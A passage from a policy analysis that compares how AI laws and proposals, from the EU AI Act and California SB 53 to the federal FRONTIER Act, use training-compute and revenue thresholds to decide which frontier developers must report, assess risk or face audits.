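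| Evidence in court, Pistillo and colleagues | Harm was easier to foresee | A court weighs it with other facts | Yes, the developer can offer evidence against it |
| Approval before training, Belfield | The planned run might be too risky | The company must persuade the regulator first | Yes, a convincing risk assessment allows the run |
| Limit on large jumps, Anderljung and colleagues | The model would go too far beyond any known to be safe | The developer must train a smaller model first | Yes, the limit rises when a larger model proves safe |
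| "Frontier" threshold, online outline | The model might become dangerous during training | Inspectors watch the run and can pause it | Yes, the developer can appeal against a pause |
| "Horizon" threshold, online outline | The run is too dangerous to allow by default | A ban | Yes, if the expert board and all the governments accept the safety case |
| Danger threshold, Miotti | The model is unsafe until its developer shows otherwise | No training without positive evidence of safety | In principle, though nobody yet knows how to supply the evidence |
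| Moratorium threshold, Miotti | The system is too dangerous to build | A ban, with an exception for the consortium in *Taking control* | Yes, if an international agency finds compelling evidence of safety |
| Strict Threshold, Scher and colleagues | An unauthorised developer is aiming at superintelligence | A ban, backed by sanctions or stronger measures | Not by testing the model, but the coalition can grant exceptions or change the limit |

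## Whether the laws use thresholds as the researchers proposed

The bans remain proposals. The thresholds in orders, statutes and bills trigger requirements for reports, tests and safety plans, which is closer to what Heim and Koessler wanted. They also proposed basing safeguards on test results, releasing harmless models from the requirements and regularly revising the threshold.

The table compares eight texts on these points as of September 2026. "Compute alone" refers to duties that apply regardless of how rich the developer is.

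| Text and status | Threshold | Duties from compute alone | Second criterion | Can a developer get out by showing low risk? | Who updates the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, revoked January 2025 | 10^26 | Report plans, security measures and red-teaming results | None | No | Secretary of Commerce, regularly |
| EU AI Act, in force | 10^25 | Notify, evaluate, reduce risks, secure the model, report incidents | None, though the Commission can add models below the threshold | Yes, the classification is only a presumption | European Commission |
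| California SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | 10^26 | None | Training compute worth over $100 million | No | A state agency, yearly from 2027 |
| California SB 53, in force | 10^26 | Publish a transparency report, report incidents | Revenue over $500 million for a safety framework and risk assessments | No | Legislature, after yearly official recommendations |
| New York RAISE Act as amended, takes effect January 2027 | 10^26 | Publish a transparency report, report incidents | Revenue over $500 million for a safety framework | No | Number is in the statute, and regulators can write implementing rules |
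| Illinois SB 315, takes effect January 2027 | 10^26 | Publish a transparency report, report incidents | Revenue over $500 million for a safety framework and yearly audits | No | Number is in the statute |
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | 10^26 | None | Revenue over $50 million for reports, over $500 million for a framework and audits | No | Congress, after yearly official recommendations |
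| FRONTIER Act, introduced July 2026 | 10^26 | Lightest of three tiers | Revenue and AI spending for the upper two tiers | No | Commerce Department, upwards only |

### The executive order

In 2024 Heim and Koessler judged that the American order used its threshold in line with their proposal. The order required companies training or planning to train a model above 10^26 operations to tell the government, describe how they protected the model's parameters from theft, and share their red-teaming results and any safeguards they had added in response.

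The order did not require companies to test or secure their models. Heim and Koessler thought the duty to report would have much the same effect as such a requirement, since a company with nothing to report would look irresponsible. They welcomed the pressure to test but had a reservation about the pressure to secure models, because they wanted companies to be able to relax their precautions once they had established that a model fell below some level of capability.

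The Secretary of Commerce was to revise the threshold "as needed on a regular basis", after consulting three other cabinet secretaries and the Director of National Intelligence. By July 2024, six months before the order was revoked, no company had officially reported a model above 10^26 operations, so there was little time to see what officials would do with the reports.

### The EU AI Act

European lawmakers gave compute a smaller role in the definition but attached more duties to it. The act places special duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities. The European Commission can also add a model to this class based on criteria such as its parameter count, training data and users. Under one of these criteria, the act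 presumes that a model has wide reach once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Heim and Koessler expected compute to matter most in the near term, because it was the most concrete of these tests.

They concluded that the EU, too, mostly used its threshold as they recommend. Notification and incident reports give regulators the oversight the researchers had in mind, and evaluations and risk assessments provide the scrutiny. But the act also requires the developer of any model in the class to reduce systemic risks and keep the model secure. This seems to go beyond what the researchers think a compute threshold should decide, since a developer could have to put safeguards in place before anyone has found a danger.

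They thought a code of practice could solve the problem by stating which safeguards a developer needs based on its test results. The code, which independent experts finished in July 2025, does much of this. Companies that sign it define tiers of risk by what a model can do, and plan safeguards for each tier. However, each company sets its own tiers, and a company that does not sign can show in some other way that it complies.

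Accounts differ on what a developer must prove to take its model out of the class. Heim and Koessler say it must show that the model poses no systemic risk. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an article for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, Maldonado says it must show that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The difference matters if a company builds the most capable model in the world and thorough tests find nothing dangerous in it. The company could shed the special duties on Heim and Koessler's account, as their proposal requires, but not on Maldonado's, because no other model is more advanced.

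The act's wording gives some support to both accounts. It defines the class by comparison with the most advanced models, but it also lets a developer argue that a model's specific characteristics keep it from presenting a systemic risk. Maldonado's version would partly make up for an outdated threshold, because the further 10^25 falls behind the largest runs, the more developers can truthfully say that their models lag behind the most advanced ones. Each developer would still have to notify the Commission and argue its case for each model.

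The act instructs the Commission to amend the threshold when technology makes this necessary, but Maldonado still gives it as 10^25 in her article, written after Illinois passed its law in July 2026. This is hard to reconcile with Heim and Koessler's reading of the act, under which the threshold should move with the frontier. They also criticise the instructions, which mention better algorithms and hardware as reasons for a change but omit a better understanding of which models are risky and changes in how well society can cope with them, both of which they consider crucial.

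### California's first attempt

SB 1047 would have imposed the heaviest duties of the eight texts. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model against theft and be able to shut it down completely. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and from 2026 would have needed a yearly outside audit.

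Some of this matches Heim and Koessler's scheme. The early duties were precautions, and the ban on release depended on the developer's assessment of the model, not on its compute. Unlike the scheme, the bill had no exemption for models that turned out to be harmless. An early version let developers exempt a model after determining that it lacked hazardous capabilities, but legislators removed that provision.

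When Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, he objected that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. This objection applies to any filter based on compute. He did not propose another way to choose models for testing, but he asked three scholars to lead a group that would advise the state.

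### The expert report and SB 53

The group's report, by Bommasani and colleagues, appeared in June 2025. It takes no position on any bill. On scope, it advises lawmakers to start from the outcome they want and choose a threshold to suit it. Rules about disclosure, outside assessment and accident reporting may each need a different threshold. Compute is only one possible measure, and the number of people a model reaches is another.

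SB 53, which Newsom signed three months later, follows part of this advice. It sets one test for disclosure and a narrower one for the larger duties. Each year, a state department must recommend whether to update the definitions. It could recommend replacing compute with another measure, an option the experts wanted to keep open. But the department can only recommend, so the threshold stays at 10^26 until the legislature changes it.

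The report and the act also use "frontier" differently. Bommasani and colleagues apply it to the most capable models, and their examples from March 2025 include DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. R1 is built on V3, whose pre-training took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, far below the act's threshold of 10^26. QwQ-32B has about 32 billion parameters, and pre-training a model of that size with 10^26 FLOP would take about 520 trillion tokens, 33 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Neither is therefore a frontier model under SB 53. The act's definition covers the models with the largest training runs, and in the spring of 2025 those were only some of the models that the state's advisers placed at the frontier.

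### New York and Illinois follow

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began with a definition closer to SB 1047's. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026), that definition combined the 10^26 threshold with a floor of $100 million in compute costs. It also covered distilled models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026.

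Morrison Foerster explain in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* that the amendment replaced the compute-based definition of a large developer with SB 53's test of $500 million in annual revenue. Maldonado notes that it also removed the rule on distilled models. That rule covered one of the main ways a model below a compute threshold can gain dangerous abilities, so the amended law is a weaker filter than the original. The benefit is that companies face similar rules in New York and California.

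Illinois used the same two numbers in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, and added a yearly outside audit for large developers. The audits start in 2028, and neither California nor New York requires them, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that auditors will check whether a company complies with its own standards. A company could therefore pass by writing an undemanding framework and following it.

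### A second test based on money

The three state laws use compute alone to bring new models to regulators' attention. They use it much less to make companies study the risks, which was the other purpose Heim and Koessler gave for a threshold.

Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report when it releases the model, and must report serious safety incidents. In California, the basic report includes the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Only developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must also publish a framework for identifying and responding to dangerous capabilities.

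Like the researchers' scheme, the state laws use two tests in sequence, but the second measures the company's revenue, which is less closely related to danger than compute is. A start-up with $10 million in revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would have to describe the model publicly, but no state would require it to find out whether the model can help someone build a weapon.

The state laws address capability at a later stage. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), a large developer's framework must contain thresholds for catastrophic risk and measures to reduce it. This resembles Heim and Koessler's second step, except that the company sets the thresholds and no official has to approve them.

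The gap for small developers may not matter much in practice, because few companies can pay for a run of 10^26 operations without substantial revenue or a rich parent company, whose revenue counts towards the total. A start-up that releases a leading model may also pass $500 million in revenue quickly. But the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that reaches that figure in March 2027 has the larger duties only from January 2028, and it may have released several models by then.

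None of the three laws exempts a developer that shows its model is harmless. Heim and Koessler want such an exemption mainly to protect companies from costly and unnecessary precautions, and a small developer that only has to publish a short report would gain little from it. It would matter more to large developers, which must maintain their frameworks, and in Illinois pay for audits, even if every test has been reassuring, though their frameworks can provide for lighter safeguards in such cases.

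### The federal bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and the revenue test of $500 million, and adds a lower revenue test under which a company with $50 million or less in revenue would not count as a frontier developer. The start-up in the example would have no obligations under the bill, even if its model were the largest in the world.

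The draft is closer to the researchers' proposal in its treatment of large companies. Government-licensed independent organisations would audit each large developer at least twice a year, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026). They would judge whether the company's framework was good enough to control catastrophic risk and whether the company had followed it. None of the state laws requires an outside assessment of the danger.

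From 2028, the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, would recommend each year whether to change the definitions. The rules on transparency and audits would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. If Congress had passed the draft at the end of 2026, the director would have made only two yearly recommendations before the rules lapsed. An expiry date is a crude way to keep a threshold current, but it prevents an outdated one from staying in force just because no one updated it.

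The sponsors later split the draft into 11 bills. The part on frontier models became the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. Its published text prints the compute threshold as "10✖26", presumably a slip for 10^26. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the bill would set obligations according to what a system can do. The bill's definitions, however, refer only to compute, revenue and spending:

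- A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model above the compute threshold.
- A large frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years.
- A very large frontier developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the same period.

Large developers would publish a framework and pay for a yearly audit of their compliance with it. Only very large ones would need a licensed organisation to judge whether the framework is adequate. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a company's development work if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). That power follows the researchers' principle that the heaviest measures should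 depend on evidence of danger.

The spending tests resemble Ball and Ramakrishnan's idea of regulating companies by what they spend on AI research. They proposed a threshold of $1 billion a year instead of a compute threshold, whereas the bill requires a similar sum, spread over three years, in addition to its compute and revenue thresholds. A developer has to meet every condition, so each one reduces the number of developers that qualify. A laboratory that had spent $2 billion but had not yet sold anything would remain in the lowest tier.

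In September 2026 the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a floor vote was possible in December. His June draft would have barred states from regulating AI model development for three years, which would have affected the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

### Which jobs compute still does

The executive order and the EU act use compute alone as an initial filter to pick out models for closer attention. State laws use compute alone to decide which models require disclosure, but use both compute and revenue to decide which developers must assess risks. Under the June draft, disclosure would also depend on revenue.

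**A test before training.** The order covered planned runs, and SB 1047 would have required precautions before training began. The EU requires a developer to give notice within two weeks of knowing that its model will pass the threshold. The state laws make little use of the chance to act before training, because the transparency report is due only on release. Under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a company would have 90 days to publish its framework after it first qualified as a large developer. If it qualified by starting its first large run, and the run took three months, training could finish before the framework was due. That would be too late for the early security that Heim and Koessler want.

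The executive order relied on a high compute threshold to spare small developers, and SB 1047 added a test based on the cost of compute. The state laws and the federal bills use revenue or spending to do this. EU lawmakers relied mainly on compute, although a start-up could afford a training run at their threshold.

Every legal text uses compute to identify the most advanced models. The EU defines these models by capability and treats compute as evidence of it, while the American texts define them by compute. The American threshold will therefore go out of date as more models exceed it, but the revenue test will hide some of this effect by limiting the larger duties to a small group of rich companies.

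State legislators also eased the dilemma over whether to lower the compute threshold as algorithms improve or raise it to spare poorer developers, because they used revenue to protect small developers. If revenue decides who bears the heavy duties, legislators can lower the compute threshold to keep track of dangerous abilities with little burden on start-ups, which would only have to report on each release and give notice of any incidents. None of the three states has lowered its threshold.

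The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise the thresholds, but lowering them would take a new law. The department would have to set each threshold at the level that best separates risky models from the rest, taking better algorithms into account. But if officials found that models just below a threshold had become dangerous, they would have no power to include them.

The department would also have to review the thresholds only every two years, far less often than Heim and Koessler recommend. An increase could not take effect until 180 days after publication.

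### The case for a definition that moves

Maldonado argues that none of these definitions has a strong technical basis. She cites Epoch AI's projections to show that the 10^26 threshold will cover far more models than officials intended, and she calls the result a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk. The laws can also miss capable models that need little training compute.

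The burden of compliance depends on the second test, revenue. Under the state laws, a start-up above 10^26 operations has few duties, while a company with $500 million in revenue has many more, and more money to meet them. The argument is strongest against the EU act, which imposes its full set of duties at a lower compute threshold and has no revenue test.

Her list of ways to get a capable model with little compute includes distillation, quantisation (storing a model's parameters with less precision), pruning (removing some of them) and sparse upcycling (turning a finished model into a mixture-of-experts model). Only distillation clearly falls outside the American laws, because a distilled model has its own, much smaller compute total. The other methods start from the finished model, and California's law adds the compute of the original training run to that of any later modification, so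 a pruned version of a covered model probably stays covered.

She wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to work with companies on a definition based on dangerous capabilities, and to update it regularly. Such a definition would be hard to apply under the EU act or SB 1047, which impose some duties before anyone can test the model. It would suit the state laws better, since most of their duties begin at release.

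If test results decided whether a law applied, a start-up with a harmless model would have to pay for tests just to find out whether it was covered. Lawmakers could avoid this by keeping a cheaper measure, such as training compute, to decide who has to test.
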